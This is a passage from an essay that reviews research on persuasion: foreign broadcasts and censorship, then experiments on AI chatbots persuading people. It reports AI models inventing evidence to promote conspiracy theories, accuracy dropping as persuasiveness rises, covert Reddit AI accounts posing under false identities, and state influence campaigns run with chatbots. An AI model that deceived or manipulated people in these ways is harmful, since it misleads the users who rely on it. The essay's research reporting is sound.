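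Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reproduced most of the results using the original data and code, but found that some were fragile. About 80% of the women surveyed in Tamil Nadu appeared to accept that a husband may beat his wife if her family fails to provide expected gifts such as jewelry, whereas a national health survey had found only 3%. The interviewers had actually asked about a wife who misuses household money. Without that question, the effect of cable on attitudes to beating became smaller and only marginally significant. When Iversen and Palmer-Jones counted only women who rejected beating under all circumstances, they found no effect.

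The result on women's say over their own lives held up better, at least on Jensen and Oster's own measure. But cable had no effect on women without schooling, who made up 54% of the sample. Iversen and Palmer-Jones also warned that the survey was too small to detect effects of this size reliably. In a small study, only large estimates stand out from chance, so the effects it finds are often exaggerated or false.

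Women may also have learned from television which answers an educated interviewer would approve of. If so, their answers could have changed faster than their beliefs or their husbands' behavior.

Jensen and Oster responded to an earlier reanalysis by Iversen and Palmer-Jones, *TV, female empowerment and demographic change in rural India*, which found that cable increased women's autonomy specifically in households that did not own a television. These women may have watched at a neighbor's house or picked up new ideas from women who did, but the survey's small size makes it hard to tell.

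If women did become less willing to accept beating, few people would call this erosion. Many of the women would probably have endorsed the change beforehand if asked in private, though some of their husbands and mothers-in-law would not. Yet the serials worked in the way a society might fear from a rich neighbor, by showing attractive people who lived differently.

### Access without interest

East Germans and Croats seem to have tuned in mainly for entertainment, and got the channels' other content along with it. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what happens when people gain access to foreign news they have not asked for. Unlike studies of broadcast signals, theirs was a true experiment. Between 2015 and 2017, they randomly assigned university students in Beijing either to receive uncensored internet access or to keep using the censored internet. SCCEI's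 *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* reports 1,400 students, while Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views*, which describes an earlier version of the paper, reports 1,800.

Free access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive information. Chen and Yang then encouraged some of them to do so, and these students kept reading after the encouragement ended. They also became more pessimistic about China's economy, more skeptical of its government and more likely to plan on graduate school abroad. According to a summary by Lantern, access with encouragement moved the median student from the 47th to the 56th percentile across all the outcomes.

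Students at Beijing universities are not typical of China, and some of the changes were only in what students intended to do. The students who received encouragement might also have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear, though wanting to please them seems unlikely to explain why the students kept reading.

The experiment supports the idea that a speaker can reach people without getting them to listen. It also suggests that lack of interest is a weak defense, since temporary encouragement was enough to overcome it. Chen and Yang's calculations indicate that China's censorship could survive even if many citizens gained uncensored access, because few would use it to look for sensitive news and those few would pass on little of what they learned. Yang told the American Economic Association that people had long thought about the supply of information and also needed to think about the demand.

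Demand for foreign entertainment varies widely between societies. North Koreans risk prison to watch South Korean dramas, while a Beijing student already has more films and games than she has time for. A restrained society that produced enough of its own entertainment might need less censorship. This would help little if its members wanted something entertainment could not provide, such as higher wages.

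### When nobody is left to compare

Studies of uneven reception measure the difference between people with a signal and people without one, so they miss anything that happens to both. Suppose foreign television changes the minds of 5% of people in villages that receive it, and those people persuade 3% of people in villages that don't. A comparison of the villages will find an effect of only 2 percentage points. If the government responds to the broadcasts by changing what it teaches in every school, the comparison will miss the effect of that too.

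How much this matters depends on how readily people pass on what they have heard. If each newly persuaded person persuades 0.1 others on average, the total is 1/(1 − 0.1), or about 1.1, times the original number. If each persuades 0.8 others, the total is five times the original number. Chen and Yang found that students passed on little, but political news is unusually awkward to bring up in a country that censors it, whereas people can copy a neighbor's clothes or working hours without saying anything.

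A small effect can also become large when everyone is exposed. Suppose broadcasts have a threshold, like the one for newcomers in the model of children who copy the majority. A few villages near the border could then watch a foreign channel for decades and hardly change, while the same channel could transform a country where every village received it.

Once everyone has access to a broadcast, researchers can only compare people who got it early with people who got it late. *Voting Alone?* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2013) makes this comparison within Italy for Mediaset, the commercial television network owned by Silvio Berlusconi. When he first ran for office in 1994, his party did one to two percentage points better in towns that had received the network before 1985 than in towns that had received it later. This difference measures the effect of receiving the network a few years earlier,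 which could be a small part of its effect on Italy as a whole or nearly all of it.

The same limitation affects Hennighausen's finding about effort and luck. After reunification, people in Dresden could watch the same channels as other East Germans. If the gap in beliefs between Dresden and the other districts eventually closed, the early viewers might have returned to their earlier views, or Dresden might have caught up with them. The first outcome would reassure a society worried about its values, while the second would mean that all of East Germany had changed.

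## Experiments on how well AI persuades

Researchers who study AI persuasion can decide at random who is exposed to it, whereas those who study broadcasts depend on accidents of geography to separate viewers from nonviewers. In the usual experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement, such as a proposed law, on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each of them to chat with an AI system that tries to persuade them or with one that discusses something harmless. Afterward everyone rates the statement again. If agreement averages 58 in the first group and 48 in the second, the persuasive effect is 10 points.

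An average shift of 10 points on a 100-point scale can mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that one person in ten went from complete disagreement to complete agreement while nobody else moved. Some researchers therefore also count how many people end up supporting the proposal.

Early results were mixed. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories and that the effect lasted. Other studies of early systems found that AI was, on average, no more persuasive than humans. Developers have since replaced those systems several times.

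### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models argue with 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues. Some participants only read a 200-word persuasive text, which moved them by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 points when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same two models moved people by about 9 and 10.5 points. The conversations also took much longer than reading the text, so the extra time may explain part of the difference.

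Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. The training that developers add afterward mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Many models of that size can run on a laptop, so a persuader doesn't need to be rich, and a small society could afford the same tool.

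Knowing a participant's views and background made the AI more persuasive by less than half a point on average, although many people worry that AI will tailor its arguments to each listener. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

Facts, or claims that looked like facts, made more difference. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to concentrate on facts and evidence, the effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the basic instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which campaigners listen at length and share personal experiences. Across the rhetorical strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points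 more persuasion.

Instructing a model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive, however. In the first experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), the same instruction made little difference for three of the four models that received it. With GPT-4.1, the share of people who agreed rose by 13 percentage points with the instruction, compared with 17 without it.

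*Just the Facts* (2026) tests the role of facts more directly by comparing several versions of a conversation meant to weaken belief in a conspiracy theory, including one without facts. An AI that supplied facts and counterarguments without trying to persuade reduced belief by about 12 points, and so did one that treated the exchange as a debate. Every version except the one without facts very probably kept at least half of the original effect.

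### Voters and candidates

Many people have never thought hard about a given policy, so their opinion of it may be easy to change, but they usually know more about the candidates in a national election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues ran before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In each experiment, a chatbot argued for one of the leading candidates.

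Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the American experiment had 2,306 participants, who knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Kamala Harris's supporters moved almost four points toward Donald Trump after about six minutes with a chatbot that favored him. Trump's supporters moved about 2.3 points toward Harris. Few people in either group changed how they planned to vote. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, participants moved about 10 points toward their less favored candidate.

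Americans had been hearing about Trump for years, which may be why a few more minutes of persuasion made so little difference. The same team also shifted opinions in Massachusetts by 10 points or more on legalizing psychedelic drugs, a less familiar question. If familiarity protects people from persuasion, a society's oldest and most discussed values should be harder to change than its views on a new trade treaty.

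Vargiu and Nai note that political advertising probably shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, but the chatbot experiments mostly measured warmth toward a candidate rather than votes. Chen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by showing some participants a campaign video and letting others chat with an AI. Both concerned whether immigrants in the country illegally should qualify for the lower college fees that state residents pay. The video raised the share in favor by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by about 20.

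The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words, so the chatbots had more time to persuade people. A campaign can also show a video to people who would never agree to talk to a chatbot.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The first three experiments used ten UK policies as topics. Participants were not told whether their partner was a person or a machine.

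The human persuaders included 87 of the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions) and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
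|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | about 9.7 | 4.2 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward they made about 50% more checkable claims, but they became only slightly more persuasive, and the difference could have been chance.

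The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come from how much it can say in a given time, rather than from any special insight into people. This fits the 2025 finding about facts, but slowing the AI down also made listeners enjoy the conversation less and feel less understood.

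Some features of the experiment favored the AI. Nobody could copy and paste, so the debaters had to type everything instead of using answers they had prepared. All the conversations were in writing and between strangers. A rabbi who has known a family for twenty years might do much better than a debating champion typing to a stranger.

A restrained society probably could not protect its members from such a persuader by training better speakers. It could require chatbots to keep political messages short and slow, but in these experiments that cut the AI's effect by only about 4 points, to nearly 10. It could also give its members an AI that produces opposing arguments just as fast, but the experiments did not test this because each conversation had only one persuader.

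### Whether truth helps

In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the AI's claims were accurate, but the models that persuaded best tended to be less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 16 points, or by 26 points if they had started out opposed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

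Rand, who worked on both the UK experiments and the election study, told Science News that lies are no more compelling than truth, but that a chatbot that has to supply many facts will run out of good ones and start using worse ones. When the researchers told a model to make things up, its accuracy fell slightly but it became no more persuasive, which supports his view.

But false claims were not noticeably less persuasive than true ones, either. In the 2026 experiments, participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

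In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Fact-checking classified 91% of these theories as false. The researchers then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against each person's theory, and allowed it to invent evidence.

In the first study, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when the AI debunked it. The standard version produced about the same changes in both directions. Arguing for the truth was not consistently more persuasive on average, but it produced more of the largest changes. Debunking moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for promotion.

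When the researchers in the third study told the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments, debunking still lowered belief by 11 points, but promotion now raised it by only 4.6. Sometimes the AI started by setting out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was only about two-thirds as effective as before.

The AI could mislead people even with accurate claims, by choosing which true things to mention. In the first two studies, the most accurate quarter of the conversations in which the AI promoted a belief still strengthened that belief by about 11 points. A neighbor could discredit a society's schools in the same way, by spreading true stories about bad teachers.

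Developers can also build in a preference for accuracy. Costello and colleagues ran a fourth study with newer models:

| Model | Rise in belief when promoting | Fall in belief when debunking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23 points | 17 points |
| Grok 4 | 21 points | 19 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16 points | 25 points |

GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theories or argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. This kind of safeguard protects people only from persuaders who have to use that model, and a hostile government could use another or train its own.

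In the fourth study, debunking changed what participants said they would share more than promotion did. Participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would probably share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would probably share one opposing it rose by 22. When the three models in the table promoted the theory, the proportion who would probably share a supportive post rose by only 4 to 9 points, which could be due to chance. If people behave this way with real posts, those who come to believe a falsehood will persuade fewer others than those who come to doubt it.

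### Corrections and warnings

For ethical reasons, Costello and colleagues told participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory that the AI had probably used false claims. They then had these participants talk to a second AI, which used the transcript of the first conversation to rebut it. In the first study, participants' belief in the theory then fell by 19.2 points, to almost 6 points below its level before the experiment.

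In that study, one misleading conversation raised belief by 13.6 points and one corrective conversation lowered it by 19.2. If the two cost the same and effects are proportional to spending, a defender has to spend about 70 cents to offset each dollar the attacker spends. This makes *r* about 0.7, which slightly favors the defense.

But the defender had unusual advantages. It knew who had been misled and exactly what they had heard. It also responded within minutes and had the last word. In practice, a society may not know that a conversation took place. Rebuttal also works best on factual claims. An AI can show someone that the trails behind airplanes are water vapor, but if a film has made someone want a bigger house, there may be no false claim to rebut.

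Warning people in advance would take less effort than correcting them afterwards. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. A different warning seems to have worked better in the two studies, with 3,208 people in total, described in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). Participants who were told that someone can instruct an AI to persuade, and that it may therefore give biased or selective information, were harder to persuade. This warning may have helped because it gave them a reason to doubt the AI's facts as well as its purpose.

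People who doubt an AI may also reject what it gets right. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an AI argued against people's misconceptions. Telling people that the AI was politically biased made it less persuasive, so more of them kept their misconceptions. They were also less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

### How long the effects last

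In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. About a third of the effect on American voters also lasted a month. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the contests with debaters and canvassers, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions again, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

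About 14% of the AI's original effect thus remained. If the effect faded by 60% every month, only 1% would be left after five months and about 0.01% after ten. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and topics, but it suggests that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part lasts much longer.

Even a small lasting effect could matter if people talk to a persuasive AI repeatedly. Suppose that each conversation moves someone by 13 points and that 14% of this never fades. Each conversation would then leave a permanent shift of 1.8 points, and a year of monthly conversations would leave about 22. But the second conversation may well do less than the first, since the AI has already used its best arguments, or it might do more if the listener has come to trust the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues name the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future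 research.

### From opinions to actions

People who tell a researcher they have changed their minds may not act on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their names and email addresses, and agree to receive messages from the organization behind the petition.

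A conversation of about seven minutes made them 12.8 percentage points more likely to do so in the first study and 19.7 points more likely in the second. In the first study, they also gave about 8 pence more of their bonus to the organization.

Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first study, the effect on people's opinions had almost no correlation with the effect on whether they signed a petition, though a comparison of so few combinations could have missed a moderate correlation. Of the eight strategies compared in the second study, giving facts about the issue was among the best at raising support for a petition but the worst at getting people to sign it, raising the signing rate by 16 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21, and letting the AI mix all the strategies raised it by 24. The low rank of facts is hard to explain if action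 simply follows opinion.

Opinions changed most among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mainly from those who already did. Russian television similarly helped pro-Russian parties in Ukraine by influencing people already sympathetic to them. A neighbor that wanted a society to sell its harbor might therefore gain more by mobilizing residents who favor the sale than by converting those who oppose it, and polls before the vote would then show little change.

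In the final experiment comparing AI with human persuaders, participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by 21.

Participants could give at most £1, which they had only just received. On the street and at the door, the firm had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. Persuading a stranger to give that much may take different skills. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

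### Persuading people to cooperate or defect

Most of these experiments used a mixture of causes, so they can't show whether some values are inherently easier to spread than others. *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) came closer by having AI argue for cooperation in some groups and for selfishness in others. The 1,283 participants played a game about preventing a flood, usually in groups of five. In each of five rounds, every player received 10 tokens and decided how many to contribute. If contributions averaged at least 6 tokens per player, everyone kept the tokens they hadn't contributed. Otherwise, there was an 80% chance that everyone lost everything for that round. Players made a first choice, talked with the AI, and then made a final choice.

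| AI's message | Average contribution | Safe rounds out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6.3 tokens | 3.8 |
| Cooperate | 6.6 tokens | 4.2 to 4.3 |
| Be selfish | 5.4 to 5.6 tokens | 2.0 to 2.5 |

The cooperative AI helped in the first round, but its effect soon faded, even though it spoke to players in every round. The selfish AI had a larger effect, which lasted throughout the game. Players who listened to it ended up poorer on average because their groups failed so often.

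The rules of the game may explain much of this apparent asymmetry in persuasion. Groups without an AI already contributed slightly more than they needed to on average, and a player in a safe group gains nothing by contributing more. The selfish AI also asked for bigger changes, typically suggesting that players give two or three fewer tokens, while the cooperative AI suggested giving about one more. Once a group had failed, its members may have stopped trusting one another, which would have kept contributions low without any further persuasion.

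A society that holds back from expanding faces a similar problem if each member could gain by abandoning that restraint. Suppose its members have agreed to leave a forest standing, and a neighbor wants the timber. The neighbor only has to persuade some of the owners that cutting their own few trees won't make a difference, not that forests are worthless. The other owners may start cutting when they see the gaps.

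### What a paid conversation leaves out

Nearly all of these participants were paid for their attention. In the contests with human persuaders, a typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes, and people earned about £12 an hour. Without pay, many would have left or never started. If only one person in ten would talk to the AI for free, an effect of 13 points among those who talk becomes 1.3 points across the population. Volunteers might also differ from paid participants, perhaps by being more curious or already having doubts.

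The AIs in these experiments also had no opponent arguing against them. Even in the corrections that Costello and colleagues arranged, the misleading AI could not reply. Vargiu and Nai point out that voters normally hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them. Two equally persuasive AIs might cancel each other out, or people might believe whichever spoke last. If persuasion depends on the number of claims, the side that can afford more conversations would have the advantage.

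Each conversation also dealt with one issue, whereas a way of life consists of many beliefs and habits that support one another. This might make a way of life harder to change, since someone who begins to doubt the Sabbath still has a family that keeps it. But a change in one belief might also spread to others. Costello and colleagues found that people who came to believe one conspiracy theory became somewhat more inclined to believe others that the AI had not mentioned.

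The longest follow-up covered less than a year, and the field experiment closest to ordinary use lasted eight weeks, but cultural absorption can take generations. The measured effects might disappear long before then, or they might be the first small part of a change that takes decades.

The biggest gap in these experiments is that they measured opinions rather than values. The AI had a larger advantage over human persuaders among people who knew little about the issue, as we would expect if it persuades by supplying information. Someone who has kept the Sabbath all her life already knows a lot about it, and new facts may have nothing to do with why she keeps it. But values often rest on factual beliefs, and an AI might target those instead, for example by persuading her that hardly anyone her age still keeps the Sabbath.

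To test for value erosion, researchers would first have to ask people which changes in themselves they would accept after careful reflection. They would then have to expose some of these people to years of persuasion and check whether the resulting changes were ones they had said they would accept. An ethics committee would be very unlikely to approve this, especially if the persuasion was likely to change participants in ways they would not accept.

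## AI persuasion and foreign AI systems in ordinary use

Most people use AI to write emails, fix code or plan dinner, not as paid participants in a persuasion experiment. To find out how a persuasive AI affects people in ordinary use, researchers have to let them use it as they please and observe the effects over time.

### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy, without announcing this and only when the policy came up naturally. The second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to persuade them.

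Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread around the average), while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. If attitudes follow a bell curve, covert argument would move someone in the middle past about 1% of the other participants, and the open conversation would move them past 14%.

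The covert effect is small enough that chance might explain it. If each group had about a thousand people, two groups given the same treatment could easily differ by 0.03 or 0.04 standard deviations, though adjusting for people's initial answers would make the comparison more precise.

An average this small could arise in two ways. The policy might have come up with only one person in ten, whose views then shifted by 0.34 standard deviations, or everyone might have heard the argument and hardly changed their views. In the first case, a neighbor that controlled a popular chatbot could gain a lot by steering more conversations toward the policy, although users might notice an assistant that kept bringing up taxes. In the second case, steering would gain it little.

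The open conversation's advantage would probably also shrink over time. In the contests between AI and expert humans, about 14% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. If the open conversation's 0.36 shrank by the same proportion, it would fall to 0.05, not far above the covert chatbot's 0.034, though the chatbot's effect might fade too.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations. That is reasonable for policy opinions, but an eight-week study of one economic issue can't show how chatbots affect a way of life. People seldom need a chatbot's help with economic policy, but they might ask one every week whether to take a job in another city, what to do about an aging mother or how strict to be with a teenager. An assistant that leaned slightly toward ambition could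 influence them each time. Kalla's participants also had an existing view to defend, which a ten-year-old who asks the same assistant about everything may not have yet.

### The cost of getting a hearing

Political scientists divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, measured how hard the first step is. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw one, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 wrote at least two.

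In the same team's survey experiment, a chatbot conversation raised support for lower college fees for immigrants in the country illegally by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that remained a month later. If the chatbot worked as well on people who came through the advertisement, about 880 of every 100,000 people who saw it would exchange two or more messages, and 44 would still have changed sides after a month. In a society with 200,000 voters, that is roughly 90 votes, enough to decide only a very close referendum.

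Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, depending on how a campaign finds people to talk to it, compared with $100 for video advertising. But they assumed that, outside the experiment, the chatbot would keep its full effect and the video only 1%. They took that 1% from the most pessimistic of the twelve experts they surveyed. The median expert said 14%, which would lower the cost of video to about $7 per persuaded voter.

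The chatbots in that study were about as persuasive as campaign videos, and newer models have since become more persuasive than the videos. If a chatbot persuaded twice as many of the people who talked to it, the cost per vote would halve, but no more people would start a conversation with it.

People may also resent AI attempts to persuade them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research leaves aside whether people consider this kind of outreach legitimate. A foreign government that sent chatbots to a small country's voters would presumably face more suspicion than a local candidate who did the same.

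### Looking for the effect in elections

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs that AI had won votes for campaigns in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found none. Such gains would be expected if AI can outargue champion debaters. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this spending but lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from 1.7% of them. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which amounts to about two or three of every thousand voters targeted.

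This is good evidence that few people listened, but weak evidence about how listeners responded. Most of the money was spent on advertisements made with AI's help, which are very different from the conversations in the experiments. The Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. A four-point polling error could also hide a one-point effect in either direction.

Political candidates are trying chatbots that text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat with little chance of winning his race in West Virginia, who calls himself "personally pretty against AI" and wants to block new data centers that local people have not agreed to. He still decided to let chatbots text voters for him, and said it was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign.

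Tadepalli thinks experiments test persuasion in "easy mode" because participants give the AI their attention, trust it by default, and probably don't hold their views very strongly. The Oxford researcher Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, largely agrees. He calls persuasiveness the easy part, whereas getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these obstacles to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, including its use by health services to help people quit smoking.

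Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for Forethought, instead takes the lack of visible influence as evidence about how capable the AI is. He guesses that its persuasive ability falls between that of an average person and that of an average professional persuader. He defines persuasion broadly, to include capturing attention, building relationships and even inventing ideologies, so getting people to listen is part of the skill, and winning a debate that nobody chose to attend is weak evidence of it. He is only moderately confident, partly because experiments may not bring out everything a model can do.

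If attention is the main obstacle to persuasion, an assistant that people already consult every day should have overcome it. Kalla's covert chatbot was in this position and still had very little effect, but its users were paying attention to their own tasks rather than to the policy.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and publicly credit any reply that changes their mind. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) recounts that researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran 34 AI accounts there between November 2024 and March 2025. The accounts posted more than 1,500 comments. The AI guessed users' gender, age, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts and used these guesses to tailor its replies.

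According to the researchers' draft, the AI comments changed people's minds at three to six times the rate of human comments. Linch reports that the AI ranked at the 98th percentile of the forum's users. The same model, GPT-4o, reached only about the 78th percentile when contractors paid by OpenAI rated arguments it wrote in the style of the forum.

This is the best evidence that AI can persuade people in everyday life, since nobody paid these users or told them to read the comments. However, they had come to the forum to hear objections, and few people ask strangers online to refute their religion. Crediting a reply also takes little effort, and doesn't show whether the user still agreed with it a month later.

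The accounts also used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counselor, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Some of their success may therefore have come from invented experience rather than better arguments. Linch thinks the deception makes the study more realistic, since anyone using AI to manipulate people outside a study would also lie.

None of the forum's users had consented, and its rules required people to disclose any use of AI. The researchers informed the moderators only after finishing. The moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish the full results. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), had justified the work by warning that malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion.

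### State influence campaigns

Governments can run covert campaigns without anyone's consent, but the known results are unimpressive. OpenAI's first report on such campaigns, from 2024, described five that had used its models. Tadepalli notes that none scored above 2 on the six-level Breakout Scale, which measures how far material spreads beyond the accounts that post it. Because nobody else was replying, some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts.

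Later campaigns were better organized. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that used its Claude model to run more than 100 fake accounts for clients with political aims in several countries. The operators used Claude to decide when each account should comment on, share or like a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral. Anthropic thought the operators cared more about building long-term relationships, which a count of viral posts would not measure.

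In February 2026 OpenAI reported on a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The posts OpenAI could trace attracted little attention, and Takaichi's party won a landslide that February.

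Researchers have rarely measured how readers respond to propaganda made with AI. Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) did so for a website with Russian ties that posed as an American news outlet and began using AI to rewrite articles in 2023. It then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and people in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones. AI made the propaganda easier to produce, but this mattered less because the website was short of readers, not articles.

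A Russian campaign targeted Moldova before its September 2025 election. A BBC reporter joined a network that paid people to post against the pro-European government. Its organizers taught recruits to write posts with ChatGPT, but warned them not to use AI so much that the posts stopped feeling natural. The BBC linked the network to at least 90 TikTok accounts, whose videos had received more than 23 million views since January in a country of about 2.4 million people. The governing party won 50.2% of the vote, down from 52.8% four years earlier. The campaign might have caused some of that loss, but so might high energy prices or voters' usual impatience with incumbents.

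A propagandist could also try to influence the AI systems that people consult. A Russian network called Pravda publishes millions of articles a year on websites that attract few human readers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots in 2025 on false claims the network had spread, and found that they repeated the claims a third of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues later got a much lower figure of 5%. They found that chatbots cited Pravda websites mostly on subjects that better sources had not covered. If so, a small society is more exposed than a large one, because fewer reliable sources cover its affairs, particularly in its own language.

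### When the assistant comes from abroad

A society may come to depend on AI from another country without anyone running an influence campaign. Its students, clerks and doctors may use the foreign system because it works well. This would change their values only if the AI reflected its makers' outlook and its users absorbed that outlook.

There is good evidence that AI models reflect their makers' outlook. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Maarten Buyl and colleagues asked models from several parts of the world to describe thousands of political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, and measured how favorable the descriptions were. Models from different regions favored different people. American models also differed from one another, mainly in how much they favored figures with progressive values. The same model could assess a figure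 differently when asked in another language, so someone who writes to an American model in Arabic may get a somewhat different outlook from someone who writes in English.

Users may pick up some of this even when the AI is not trying to persuade them. Yujin Potter and colleagues (2024) had 935 American voters discuss Joe Biden and Donald Trump with three AI models that had not been told to favor either candidate. Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. But the participants might never have raised the subject with an AI on their own.

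People may also be less guarded with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants debated matters of taste, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many thought its opinion was hard-coded, so they saw no point in trying to change it.

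Chen and colleagues found no such difference on immigration, where a chatbot that claimed to be human was as persuasive as one that admitted to being an AI. People may defend a political view against anyone, but defend their exercise habits only against someone who might give in. Much of a way of life consists of habits nobody has had to defend, so a foreign assistant might meet less resistance on those than on politics. Croats who heard Serbian radio knew who was speaking and turned against them, but someone who gets advice on a wedding speech from a foreign assistant may not think of the advice as foreign.

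### Borrowed words

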